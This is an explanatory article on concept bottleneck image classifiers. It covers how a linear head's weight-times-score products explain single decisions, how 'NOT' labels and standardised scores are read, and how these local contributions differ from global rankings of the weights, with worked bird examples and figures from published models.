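# Explaining single decisions with concept contributions: weight times activation in linear heads

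## What is a linear head over concept scores?

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two stages. It first scores an input on each of a list of named concepts ("a red head", "a crest"), then computes a score for every class from those concept scores alone. In most of these models, the second stage is a weighted sum, called a linear head ("head" is the usual word for the last layer of a neural network). Multiplying a concept's weight by its score on one photograph gives that concept's contribution to the decision on that photograph. People who build these models usually show the few largest contributions as the explanation. How far a reader can trust that explanation depends a good deal on what the scores are and how training sets the weights.

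Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), but acknowledge that the idea is older. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used it to recognise faces and Lampert and colleagues used it to identify animals. Networks that go straight from pixels to labels later overtook such models in accuracy. Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where g maps an input x to concepts and f maps concepts to a prediction, so x can affect the prediction only through the concepts. They tested it on two tasks. The first was identifying 200 bird species in a set of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, with a single linear layer as f. The version that trained both stages together misidentified 19.9 per cent of the test birds, against 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. The second task was grading arthritis in knee x-rays,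 with a small three-layer network as f. A concept bottleneck model therefore doesn't always have a linear head, and multiplying weight by activation gives each concept's contribution only when it does.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image first passes through the backbone, a large network that turns pixels into a list of numbers called features. A ResNet-50, a common backbone for photographs, produces 2,048 of them, and a single feature seldom means anything to a human reader. A concept layer, often just one matrix, converts the features into K concept scores, one for each named concept. The linear head then computes a raw score, the logit, for every class c:

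logit(c) = w(c,1) × s(1) + w(c,2) × s(2) + … + w(c,K) × s(K) + b(c)

Here s(k) is the input's score on concept k, w(c,k) is the weight that connects concept k to class c, and b(c) is the class's bias, which is the same for every input. Weights can be negative, so a high score on "a crest" might count against a species that has none. After training, the weights are fixed and only the scores change from one photograph to the next.

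Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all classes:

probability(c) = exp(logit(c)) / (exp(logit(1)) + exp(logit(2)) + …)

Softmax always gives the largest probability to the class with the largest logit, so it doesn't change the predicted class. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

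Koh and colleagues fine-tuned their backbone on the concept labels. Most later work keeps an existing backbone frozen and trains only the layers after it, which takes far less compute. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) call all such models "post-hoc" in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Some post-hoc models partly bypass the bottleneck. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a variant whose head takes in the raw backbone features alongside the concept scores, which protects accuracy. The logit is still a weighted sum, but many of its terms don't correspond to named concepts, so a list of concept contributions can cover only part of it.

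### What kind of number is a concept score?

The formula accepts any number as a score, and builders have used several kinds.

In the original design, the concept layer is a set of yes-or-no detectors. Each detector outputs a concept logit, which can be any positive or negative number, and the sigmoid function converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. The head can take either the logits or the probabilities as input. Koh and colleagues used the logits when they trained the head on the concept layer's own outputs. They also trained the head separately, on the true yes-or-no annotations. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses this separate training and gives the head predicted probabilities at test time.

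Using probabilities or logits as concept scores changes how much each concept contributes to a class score. A confident "no" is close to 0 as a probability, so it adds almost nothing to any class score. As a logit, it is a large negative number, which can change a class score substantially. Confident "yes" answers are affected too. Logits of 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.9997, which contribute almost equally, but as logits the second contributes twice as much as the first.

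Training yes-or-no detectors requires images with concept labels, which few datasets have. The concepts can instead be learned from a separate, richly labelled image collection. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) represents each concept as a direction in the backbone's feature space and computes the concept's score by projecting the image's features onto that direction.

Concept scores can also come from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which places images and text in one shared vector space. No one has to label anything, because the score for "a red head" can simply be the cosine similarity between the phrase's vector and the image's, as the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) explains. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used CLIP less directly, so that their method would work with any backbone.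 They asked GPT-3 for concepts that help to recognise each class, removed those that were too long or too close to a class name, and computed CLIP's similarity between every training image and every remaining concept. They then trained the concept layer to reproduce the pattern of those similarities across the images, with extra emphasis on images where a concept was strong, and dropped the concepts that the layer could not reproduce well enough.

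A third source is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a backbone's features from a long list of units, only a few of which are active on any one input. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained one on CLIP's features and used the unit activations as concept scores. These scores are never negative, and inactive units score exactly zero. Training doesn't name the units, so Rao and colleagues gave each one the word whose CLIP vector was closest to the unit's own, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words.

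De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, also look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, but they don't use its activations as scores, because a unit's name is only a hypothesis about what the unit responds to. Instead, they have GPT-4.1 mark each named concept as present or absent on up to 1,000 images, and they train a new concept layer on those marks. This is a fair concern for every kind of score described here. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that even random projections, which have no meaning, can support competitive class accuracy, so good predictions are poor evidence that the scores match their names.

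### Standardised scores

Raw scores for different concepts rarely share a scale. In the label-free model they have no natural scale at all: the training objective standardises a concept's outputs before comparing them with CLIP's, so multiplying every raw output for "a red head" by ten would leave the objective unchanged. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore rescale each concept after training the concept layer:

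standardised score = (raw score − training mean) / training standard deviation

Suppose the raw scores for "a red head" average 0.21 over the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A photograph with a raw score of 0.26 then has a standardised score of (0.26 − 0.21) / 0.02 = 2.5, which means it scores 2.5 standard deviations above the training average. A negative standardised score means that the raw score is below that average, not necessarily that the concept is absent according to the model.

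Standardisation also matters for fitting the head, because the method that makes a head sparse penalises large weights. If two concepts are equally useful, but one has raw scores between 0 and 0.01 and the other between 0 and 10, the first needs a weight 1,000 times larger to have the same effect on a logit. The penalty would tend to remove the first concept simply because of its units. De Santis and colleagues rescale their concept logits in the same way, explaining that their solver assumes standardised inputs. Standardising is common, but Rao and colleagues fit their head directly to the autoencoder's activations.

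### How the head becomes sparse

ImageNet, the standard large benchmark for classifying photographs, has 1,000 classes. The label-free model for it has 4,505 concepts, so the head has about 4.5 million weights. Each class has 4,505 terms, too many for a person to read. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned training so that each class kept between 25 and 35 nonzero weights on average. The finished ImageNet model had 34,550 nonzero weights, less than 1 per cent of the total.

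The zeros come from the elastic net, a penalty that training adds to the ordinary classification loss:

penalty = λ × [ (1 − α) × ½ × (sum of squared weights) + α × (sum of absolute weights) ]

The number λ sets how strong the penalty is, and α sets the mix of its two parts, L1 and L2. Oikarinen and colleagues used α = 0.99, which makes the penalty almost entirely L1, the part based on the absolute size of the weights. L1 produces exact zeros because shrinking a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the L1 penalty as much as shrinking it from 0.82 to 0.81. A weight therefore ends at zero if it improves the predictions by less than it adds to the penalty. L2 is based on the squared weights and pushes a weight towards zero less strongly as the weight gets smaller, so on its own it would leave many tiny weights. It is used here to stabilise the solution, and it also tends to bring strongly correlated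 concepts into the head together.

Most of these models use the solver from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021). After each learning step, it moves every weight a fixed distance towards zero and sets any weight that would cross zero to exactly zero. It also shrinks the weights slightly in proportion to their size, for the L2 part of the penalty. The solver starts with λ so high that only the biases remain, then lowers λ in stages, each time continuing from the previous solution. This produces a series of heads, from empty to dense, and the builder picks one. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest head whose validation accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best.

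Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, instead choose λ by setting a target for the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. They lower λ until the head's NEC is close to the target, then delete the smallest weights until it matches exactly.

Wong and colleagues applied their solver to raw backbone features, not to named concepts, so the effect of sparsity on accuracy can be separated from the effect of using named concepts. In the comparison that Oikarinen and colleagues report, an ordinary ImageNet network scored 76.13 per cent. The same backbone with a sparse head on its raw features scored 74.35 per cent, and the label-free model, equally sparse but restricted to named concepts, scored 71.95 per cent. On these figures, sparsity lowered accuracy by 1.78 points and the restriction to named concepts lowered it by another 2.40.

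Later work has made explanations much sparser with less loss of accuracy. De Santis and colleagues kept the same kind of head, with its elastic net penalty, and applied it to 2,648 concepts extracted from the backbone itself. With about five contributing concepts per class score, their model reached 72.18 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.20 per cent for the label-free design.

### A worked example

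This example uses invented numbers. It resembles an illustration from Oikarinen and colleagues, in which their model correctly identifies the bird in a photograph as a red-headed woodpecker. The toy model here has five concepts, two classes (woodpecker and cardinal) and standardised concept scores.

| Concept | Score on this photograph | Weight for woodpecker | Weight for cardinal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
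| Red head | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Black-and-white wings | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Crest | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Long straight bill | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Tree trunk | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Bias | | 0 | 0 |
| **Logit** | | **3.42** | **1.41** |

Each logit is the sum, down the rows, of score times weight:

woodpecker: (2.5 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.9) + (−0.5 × −0.6) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (1.0 × 0.2) + 0 = 3.42

cardinal: (2.5 × 1.0) + (0.8 × −0.5) + (−0.5 × 0.9) + (0.4 × −0.6) + (1.0 × 0.0) + 0 = 1.41

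The model predicts woodpecker. Since exp(3.42) is about 30.6 and exp(1.41) is about 4.1, softmax gives woodpecker a probability of 30.6 / 34.7, or 88 per cent, and cardinal the remaining 12 per cent.

The crest row is the easiest to misread. The photograph scores below average on "crest" and the woodpecker weight is negative, so their product is positive and the lack of a crest raises the woodpecker logit. The L1 penalty produces zero weights like the tree trunk's 0.0 for cardinal. With that weight, the trunk doesn't change the cardinal logit, but it still lowers the cardinal's probability a little, because it raises the woodpecker logit and softmax computes each probability from both logits.

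## How is a concept's contribution to one decision computed?

The woodpecker logit in the worked example is a sum of five products plus a bias, and each of those products is a contribution:

contribution(k, c) = w(c,k) × s(k)

The symbols are the same as in the logit formula. A concept has a separate contribution to each class, but explanations usually show only its contribution to the predicted class.

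### From scores to a bar chart

Oikarinen and colleagues set out a procedure for their label-free model that several later systems follow:

1. Standardise the input's concept scores.
2. Multiply each score by the concept's weight for the predicted class.
3. Sort the products by absolute value, so that a large negative contribution ranks above a small positive one.
4. Draw the first few as horizontal bars, keeping their signs.

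Some charts also have a bar for the remainder, which is the sum of all the contributions not shown individually. If a chart includes both the remainder and the bias, a reader can check that the bars sum to the head's output.

For the woodpecker photograph, the five contributions are 2.00, 0.72, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. A top-3 chart would contain these numbers:

| Entry | Contribution to woodpecker |
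|---|---:|
| Red head | 2.00 |
| Black-and-white wings | 0.72 |
| NOT crest | 0.30 |
| Sum of 2 other concepts | 0.40 |
| Bias | 0.00 |
| **Logit** | **3.42** |

The remainder is larger than the third entry, although each of its two concepts is smaller. Both concepts contribute 0.20, so a top-4 list would have to leave one out arbitrarily. The long straight bill has a fairly large weight (0.5) and a modest score (0.4), while the tree trunk has a small weight (0.2) and a higher score (1.0). The chart shows only the product, so a reader can't tell these cases apart.

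Sparse heads make the procedure practical because a concept with zero weight for the predicted class contributes zero, whatever its score. In the label-free ImageNet model, that leaves about 30 products to sort. Oikarinen and colleagues also charted a "miniature poodle" prediction from a version without the sparsity penalty, with a logit of 25.29 and a bias of −0.05. The chart shows the contributions of ten concepts individually and the sum of 4,512 others as a single bar. The researchers call this model practically uninterpretable because the ten named concepts account for almost none of the decision.

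### Why the sum is exact

The head computes the logit by adding up the contributions and the bias, so their sum equals the logit exactly and no contribution has to be estimated.

Explainers for ordinary networks rarely have this advantage. LIME, for example, hides different parts of an image, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. This linear model serves as the explanation, but it only approximates the classifier, and only for inputs close to that image. Oikarinen and colleagues make this objection to both LIME and SHAP, another common explainer, and add that explanations in terms of pixels can leave a lot to the reader's interpretation.

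With a linear head, anyone can test a concept's contribution by changing its score. In the worked example, setting "red head" to 0 lowers the woodpecker logit by exactly 2.00 and the cardinal logit by 2.50, because the concept has a weight for both classes. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected a mistake this way. Their model had labelled a picture of a strainer "poke bonnet", a type of hat, with a standardised score of 2.70 for "a hat". Setting that score to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer".

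The same arithmetic shows how far to change a weight. Suppose the bird in the worked example were really a cardinal. Raising the cardinal's weight for some concept by Δw, and lowering the woodpecker's by the same amount, narrows the gap between the two logits by 2 × Δw × s, where s is the concept's score. The required change is therefore:

Δw = (current gap + desired lead) / (2 × s)

The current gap is 3.42 − 1.41 = 2.01. To give the cardinal a lead of 0.2 using "red head", whose score is 2.5, each of the two weights has to change by 2.21 / (2 × 2.5), or about 0.44. The formula guarantees this result only for the photograph used to calculate the change, but the new weights apply to every photograph. Oikarinen and colleagues made five such edits to their ImageNet model, which corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong.

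Contributions add up to a logit, not a probability, so it would be wrong to say that the red head accounts for 2.00 / 3.42 of the woodpecker's 88 per cent. They also don't explain the concept scores they are computed from, such as why the photograph scored 2.5 on "red head". De Santis and colleagues list this among the limitations of all concept bottleneck models, since the final layer is interpretable but the network that predicts the concepts is still a black box. A concept score can be wrong even when the contributions add up exactly to the logit.

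### Signs and "NOT" concepts

A score and a weight can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. All of them occur in the worked example:

| Score | Weight | Contribution | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Red head, for woodpecker: 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.00 |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | Crest, for woodpecker: −0.5 × −0.6 = 0.30 |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | Black-and-white wings, for cardinal: 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.40 |
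| Negative | Positive | Negative | Crest, for cardinal: −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45 |

Oikarinen and colleagues put "NOT" before the name of any concept with a negative score. Without it, a bar labelled "crest" that points towards woodpecker would mislead readers, because a crest counts against that class. In their own example, "a red head" is the most important concept for a red-headed woodpecker, and the lack of "a rosy breast" also makes the model more confident.

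"NOT" describes the concept's score, so it doesn't show whether the concept raises or lowers the logit. In a chart for cardinal, the crest would appear as "NOT crest: −0.45", since the lack of a crest lowers the cardinal logit. Readers have to combine the word with the sign of the bar, which is easy to get wrong. To avoid confusion, Oikarinen and colleagues left out every concept with a negative score or a negative weight when they showed explanations to crowd workers. The simplified list for the woodpecker would omit the crest, although it is the third-largest contribution.

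The same word has another meaning in diagrams of a whole class. These are usually Sankey diagrams, with concepts on the left, classes on the right, and lines between them whose widths show the weights. No photograph is involved, so there are no scores, and "NOT" marks a negative weight. Both Oikarinen and colleagues and De Santis and colleagues use the label in both ways. For the toy cardinal, the two kinds of chart would disagree on two of the five concepts:

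| Concept | Label in the class diagram | Label in the chart for this photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white wings | NOT black-and-white wings (weight −0.5) | Black-and-white wings (score 0.8) |
| Crest | Crest (weight 0.9) | NOT crest (score −0.5) |

Both charts are correct. The class diagram shows that the model associates cardinals with crests and plain wings, and the other chart describes a bird with the opposite features.

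### Does a negative score mean that the concept is absent?

Srivastava and colleagues standardise the concept logits in their model, VLG-CBM, and take a negative value to mean that the concept doesn't appear in the image. A negative value is a below-average score, and whether that means the concept is absent depends on how the scores are distributed.

The reading works for a perfect yes-or-no detector, which outputs 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. If the concept appears in a share p of the training images, the standardised scores are:

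present: √((1 − p) / p)  absent: −√(p / (1 − p))

Only images without the concept get a negative score, and the size of that score depends heavily on how common the concept is. For a concept in 2 per cent of the images, presence gives a score of 7.0 and absence gives −0.14. For a concept in 90 per cent of the images, presence gives 0.33 and absence gives −3.0. The absence of a rare concept therefore contributes almost nothing unless the concept's weight is very large, while the absence of a common one can be the largest contribution in a chart.

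Graded scores are harder to interpret. Suppose a detector's logits for "feathers" average 4 over a set of bird photographs, with a standard deviation of 1. A photograph with a logit of 3 has a standardised score of −1, so the concept would appear in its chart as "NOT feathers", even though the detector gives feathers a probability of 95 per cent. The label-free model's scores have no natural scale and no natural threshold for presence.

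De Santis and colleagues attach "NOT" to concepts with "a negative logit", which could refer to the value before or after standardising. Before standardising, a negative logit means that the detector gives the concept a probability below 50%. Afterwards, it means that the concept's score is below average, as in the feathers example.

NOT-concepts are common in some models and rare in others. Srivastava and colleagues counted them in the top-5 lists for CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues had used. The label-free model had 6,687 NOT-concepts among its 28,950 entries (23.10 per cent), while VLG-CBM had 162 among the same number (0.56 per cent). The label-free model therefore averaged slightly more than one NOT-concept per list of five.

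Srivastava and colleagues consider such entries less informative, and some of their examples support this. One label-free list contains "iridescent feathers" and four NOT-concepts, among them "NOT a brown and white color scheme" and "NOT white and black coloration". Many birds fit that description. But an absence can be useful when it rules out a likely alternative, as a missing crest does for the cardinal.

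The reason the two models differ so much is less clear. When Srivastava and colleagues limited the label-free model to an average of five nonzero weights per class, four of the five entries for that bird were still NOT-concepts, so a sparser head isn't enough to remove them, at least for that bird. The difference more likely comes from how the concept layers are trained. VLG-CBM trains its layer on yes-or-no labels from an object detector. If most of those concepts are rare, then by the arithmetic above their scores would be large and positive when they are present and small and negative when they are absent, so absences would seldom reach the top five.

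VLG-CBM's low share of NOT-concepts may have a less favorable explanation. De Santis and colleagues point out that VLG-CBM looks for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it in advance. They argue that learning such a concept is nearly the same as learning the class. The concept's score would then be high whenever the model predicts that class. A low share of NOT-concepts makes a list easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the list is more accurate.

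### Earlier and later versions

Explaining a decision through a network's own concepts predates the label-free model. Srivastava and colleagues trace the idea to the self-explaining neural networks that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, which used an autoencoder to learn concepts that no one had specified beforehand. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) divided an image's activations in an existing network into components learned from labelled concepts, and measured how much each component contributed to the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues count this as an early concept bottleneck, though it didn't use that name, but they left it out of their accuracy comparison because part of the decomposition doesn't correspond to any concept.

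Most later systems still multiply weight by score, but obtain the scores differently. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) wanted explanations to show where a concept is as well as how much it contributes. They draw a red circle around one location in a training image, which makes CLIP focus on that spot, and record how well each concept matches. They repeat this across a grid of locations to get a map for every concept, then train their concept layer to produce such maps from the backbone's features. At test time, the model pools each map into one number, standardises it, and multiplies it by the class weight. The explanation lists the concepts with the largest absolute contributions, each with its map laid over the photograph as a heatmap. The heatmap shows where the concept scored highly but doesn't include the weight, so a bright region can count against the predicted class.

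In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) find concepts by factorising the backbone's activations, and score an image by its normalised similarity to each concept. Before the head, a gate subtracts a learned threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. On ImageNet, an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts pass the gate for each image, and the rest contribute nothing to any class, whatever their weights.

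Schrodi and colleagues define a concept's contribution as its weight times its similarity before the gate, but their head receives the value after the gate. For a concept with a similarity of 2.0, a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4, their definition gives a contribution of 0.80, while the head adds only 0.60 to the logit. The contributions sum to the logit only if each weight is multiplied by the value after the gate.

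Gated scores are never negative, so the gate also removes two of the four sign combinations. The sparse autoencoder activations that Rao and colleagues use are never negative either. In such models, every nonzero contribution has the same sign as its weight, so a missing crest can't raise the woodpecker logit through its own term.

Schrodi and colleagues also print the numbers behind one mistake, in which a ten-class version of their model took an electric ray for a stingray. They had named the concepts by looking at images that activated them. These three had the largest contributions to both classes:

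| Concept | Similarity | Contribution to stingray | Contribution to electric ray |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue/green dots | 5.87 | 1.77 | 0.59 |
| Blue dotted ray skin | 2.45 | 1.67 | 0.89 |
| Dotted ray skin | 1.30 | −0.93 | 0.62 |

The logits were 1.97 for stingray and 1.65 for electric ray. "Dotted ray skin" favoured the correct answer, but the other two concepts outweighed it. Two more negative contributions, −0.36 from "green" and −0.20 from a concept that the researchers could label only with a question mark, complete the top five for stingray. Srivastava and colleagues expected sparse heads to produce mostly positive contributions because they keep only the concepts relevant to a class. Schrodi and colleagues also penalise the weights to make their head sparse, yet three of the five largest contributions to the predicted class here are negative.

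De Santis and colleagues use the formula to explain why their model misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma. The error was largely due to the model detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero changes the prediction to the correct class. The formula also applies to text. Srivastava and colleagues cite several concept bottleneck models that classify text, and the calculation is the same for any that end in a linear head.

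*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed weights with weights that depend on the input, so that it can compute exact contributions from concepts in the middle of a network, many layers before the logits. It builds the network from "B-cos" layers, which have no bias terms. Each layer is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix that changes with the input. A sparse autoencoder in the middle supplies the concepts, and the later layers receive only what it reconstructs from them. Multiplying the matrices of those later layers together, along with the autoencoder's reconstruction step, gives every concept a weight for this input at each position in the image. A concept's contribution is the sum of weight times activation over all positions, and the contributions add up to the logit with no bias left over. In one example, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow supplies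 4.3 per cent of the "school bus" logit.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods, which extract concepts from a finished network and then have to approximate each concept's importance. The contributions in their method add up as exactly as those in a linear head, but the weights hold only for the input that produced them. Doubling a concept's activation won't generally double its contribution, because the weights may change too.

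## How does a contribution differ from a global reading of the weights?

A weight is the change in a class's logit when one concept score rises by one unit and the other scores stay fixed. The woodpecker weight for "black-and-white wings" is 0.9, so raising that score from 0.8 to 1.8 adds 0.9 to the woodpecker logit, and so does raising it from −3 to −2. The weight is the same for every photograph, but a contribution also depends on the individual photograph's concept score.

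A global reading uses the weights alone to describe what the model does in general, so it can rank concepts differently from a local explanation of one decision. In the worked example, the wings have the largest woodpecker weight, 0.9 against 0.8 for the red head, so a global reading would list them first. But this bird scores 2.5 on "red head" and only 0.8 on the wings. The red head therefore contributes 2.00 and the wings 0.72, which puts the red head first in a local explanation of this photograph.

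The gap can be much wider. These two rows use the same woodpecker weights on two other invented photographs:

| Photograph | Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Branch hiding part of the wings | Black-and-white wings | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bird on a trunk that fills the frame | Tree trunk | 0.2 | 6.0 | 1.20 |

The concept with the largest of the five weights has a standardised score of 0, the training average, so it adds nothing to the logit. The trunk has the smallest weight but contributes more than the wings did in the original photograph. Scores as high as 6 are unusual, but a rare concept can reach them, as the earlier one with a score of 7.0 did.

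The stingray mistake that Schrodi and colleagues documented is a real case. These are the weights behind the three largest contributions to "stingray":

| Concept | Weight for stingray | Similarity | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dotted ray skin | −0.72 | 1.30 | −0.93 |
| Blue dotted ray skin | 0.68 | 2.45 | 1.67 |
| Blue/green dots | 0.30 | 5.87 | 1.77 |

Sorting by absolute weight gives the reverse of sorting by absolute contribution. The correct class, electric ray, shows the same effect: "sand ground" has a weight of 0.35 and contributes 0.23, while "blue/green dots" has a weight of only 0.10 and contributes 0.59. Someone who had studied only the weights would have had little reason to expect the dots to contribute more.

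### Reading a class from its weights

A global reading is usually drawn as a Sankey diagram, in which a wider band means a larger weight. In the diagram Oikarinen and colleagues drew for the ImageNet classes "orange" and "lemon", citrus fruit has strong connections to both classes, orange colours connect to "orange", and yellow colours and limes connect to "lemon". In their diagram for two kinds of mountain scene, "a high elevation" connects to both classes, snow and ice connect to the snowy one, and "lava" and "crater" connect to the other.

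De Santis and colleagues drew the same kind of diagram for "modem" and "radio". The two classes share concepts related to ports, switches and antennas, but differ in indicator lights for the modem and control knobs for the radio. Their diagram for skin lesions showed that the model had learned many more concepts for common moles than for dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, perhaps because the dataset has far more photographs of moles. Some of the minor concepts for moles were about skin tone, which made little sense to the researchers. They suspect that GPT-4.1 over-interpreted the highlighting on the images when it named the concepts.

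A global reading of the weights can expose a badly built model before anyone examines a single decision. Oikarinen and colleagues trained two models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one with their usual concept filters and one without. In the unfiltered model, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car", which only repeat the class name. "Bed" also had a small positive weight, although CIFAR-10 has no beds. In the filtered model, the largest weights were on concepts for four wheels and a steering wheel.

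These diagrams leave out small weights. Oikarinen and colleagues drew only those with an absolute value above 0.05, in a model whose largest weights are usually between 0.5 and 1. De Santis and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.1. The cut-off keeps the diagrams readable, but a small weight doesn't guarantee a small contribution. At a score of 7.0, a weight of 0.05 contributes 0.35, more than the missing crest contributes in the worked example, and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.70. A concept can therefore be missing from the diagram for a class and still appear near the top of the chart for one of its members.

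The diagrams also don't show how often a concept occurs. De Santis and colleagues point out that ImageNet's "pineapple" class includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples in the field. Such a class may need many concepts, although each photograph needs only a few. The class diagram merges the two kinds of photograph into one long list without showing which concepts work together.

### Two senses of importance

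Asking which concept matters most to a class is like asking which variable matters most in a linear regression, which also predicts an outcome from a weighted sum. Researchers have long asked the regression question. Achen (1982), in *Interpreting and using regression*, separated a variable's importance for the level of the outcome from its importance for the outcome's dispersion, or how much the outcome varies. Grömping, a statistician, defines level importance as a variable's unstandardised coefficient multiplied by the variable's mean. Her own work addresses dispersion by dividing the variance of the outcome among the variables.

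Almost every photograph in a bird dataset shows feathers, so a feather detector's raw score would be high on average and vary little. With a positive weight, "feathers" could add a lot to a class's typical logit but explain almost none of the variation in that logit between photographs.

The numbers for "red head" make this concrete. Its raw scores average 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A weight of 0.8 on the standardised score is equivalent to a weight of 0.8 / 0.02 = 40 on the raw score. The two kinds of importance are then:

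level: 40 × 0.21 = 8.4

dispersion, as a standard deviation: 40 × 0.02 = 0.8

Standardising sets every concept's training mean to 0, so its level importance also becomes 0 and the 8.4 moves into the bias. The dispersion stays at 0.8, which is the standardised weight. In any head with standardised scores, a concept's absolute weight equals the standard deviation of its contribution over the training images. A Sankey diagram of such a head therefore ranks concepts by their individual dispersion. If the scores are unstandardised, as in the sparse autoencoder model of Rao and colleagues, the band widths also depend on the scores' units.

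A contribution is closer to level importance. Both multiply a slope by the concept's value, but level importance uses the average value and a contribution uses the value for one input.

Neither sense of importance is the correct one, and statisticians haven't settled the matter. Grömping (2015) reviewed importance measures for linear models and concluded that they still lacked a convincing theoretical basis. In a guidebook for social scientists, Nimon and two co-authors warn that relying too heavily on standardised coefficients gives a limited view of importance. The coefficients in a concept head are known exactly, because they are part of the model, not estimates of something in the world. Correlated concepts are a problem in both settings, because their dispersions don't add up in any simple way to the dispersion of the logit.

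### Averaging contributions over a dataset

Local explanations can also produce a global ranking. The method is to compute a concept's contribution to a class on every image, drop the signs, and take the average. Without dropping the signs, the average over the training images would be 0 for every concept with standardised scores. Since the weight is the same on every image, the calculation simplifies to:

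mean absolute contribution = |weight| × mean absolute score

This ranking matches the ranking by weight only if every concept has the same mean absolute score. Standardising doesn't ensure that. It fixes the standard deviation at 1, but the mean absolute score still depends on the shape of the distribution. For a perfect yes-or-no detector whose concept appears in a share p of the images, it is 2√(p(1 − p)). For scores that follow a bell curve, it is about 0.80. Four concepts with the same weight of 0.9 could therefore have quite different averages:

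| Distribution of the scores | Mean absolute score | Mean absolute contribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes-or-no, present in 50 per cent of images | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Bell curve | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Yes-or-no, present in 10 per cent of images | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Yes-or-no, present in 2 per cent of images | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The rare concept in the last row would rank below a bell-curve concept with a weight of only 0.4, whose average is 0.32. But on the few images where the rare concept is present, it contributes 0.9 × 7.0 = 6.3, which would probably decide the prediction. Averaging over the whole dataset favours concepts that often make a moderate difference over those that occasionally make a large one.

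Averaging over the images of one class gives a third ranking. If the rare concept appears in every image of its class and hardly anywhere else, its average within the class is 6.3, and it would probably come first. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of their 2024 paper, summarises classes by average contribution and shows the top three concepts as percentages. For "pineapple", these include the fruit's texture and its leaves. The revised version computes each contribution from the score that the head receives, which removes the mismatch in the 2024 definition. It also uses absolute values, so the bars in these summaries don't show whether a concept counted for or against the class.

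Even an average within one class can hide a concept that is decisive for some images. Suppose "yellow flesh" contributes 3.0 to the class score for photographs of peeled pineapples, which make up a fifth of the class, and nothing for the rest. Its average contribution is 0.6, although no single photograph has a contribution close to that. How to interpret a global ranking therefore depends on which images were averaged and whether the signs were kept.

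### Sparse for each class, dense overall

A model with a sparse head can use many concepts on each image, even though each class has few nonzero weights. The label-free ImageNet model has 34,550 nonzero weights and 4,505 concepts, so each concept has a nonzero weight for between seven and eight classes on average. A concept's score is almost never exactly zero, so on almost every image it changes the logits of those classes and, through softmax, the probabilities of all the others.

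Schrodi and colleagues counted these concepts. They call a concept active on an image if the value that reaches the head is nonzero and at least one class has a nonzero weight for it. They retrained the earlier models on a stronger backbone, which is why the label-free model's accuracy is higher here than the 71.95 per cent it originally reached:

| Model | Concepts available | Average active per image | ImageNet accuracy |
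|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Label-free model | 4,521 | 4,238 | 78.09% |
| VLG-CBM | 4,300 | 3,019 | 78.78% |
| Schrodi and colleagues, no selection | 3,000 | 3,000 | 79.80% |
| Schrodi and colleagues, top 42 only | 3,000 | 42 | 79.32% |

The label-free model uses 93.74 per cent of its concepts on an average ImageNet photograph. On CUB, the bird dataset, it uses an average of 211.9 of its 212 concepts.

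The last row adds a selection step for each input. The model subtracts a learned offset from every concept's similarity, keeps the 42 largest results, and sets the rest to zero before applying the head. This reduces the share of active concepts to 1.4 per cent and lowers accuracy by about half a point. The learned-threshold gate from the 2024 version remains an alternative, but it now leaves an average of 47.8 concepts active on ImageNet, compared with the 21 reported in the earlier paper. The reduction is smaller on CUB, where 64.2 of 200 concepts stay active on average.

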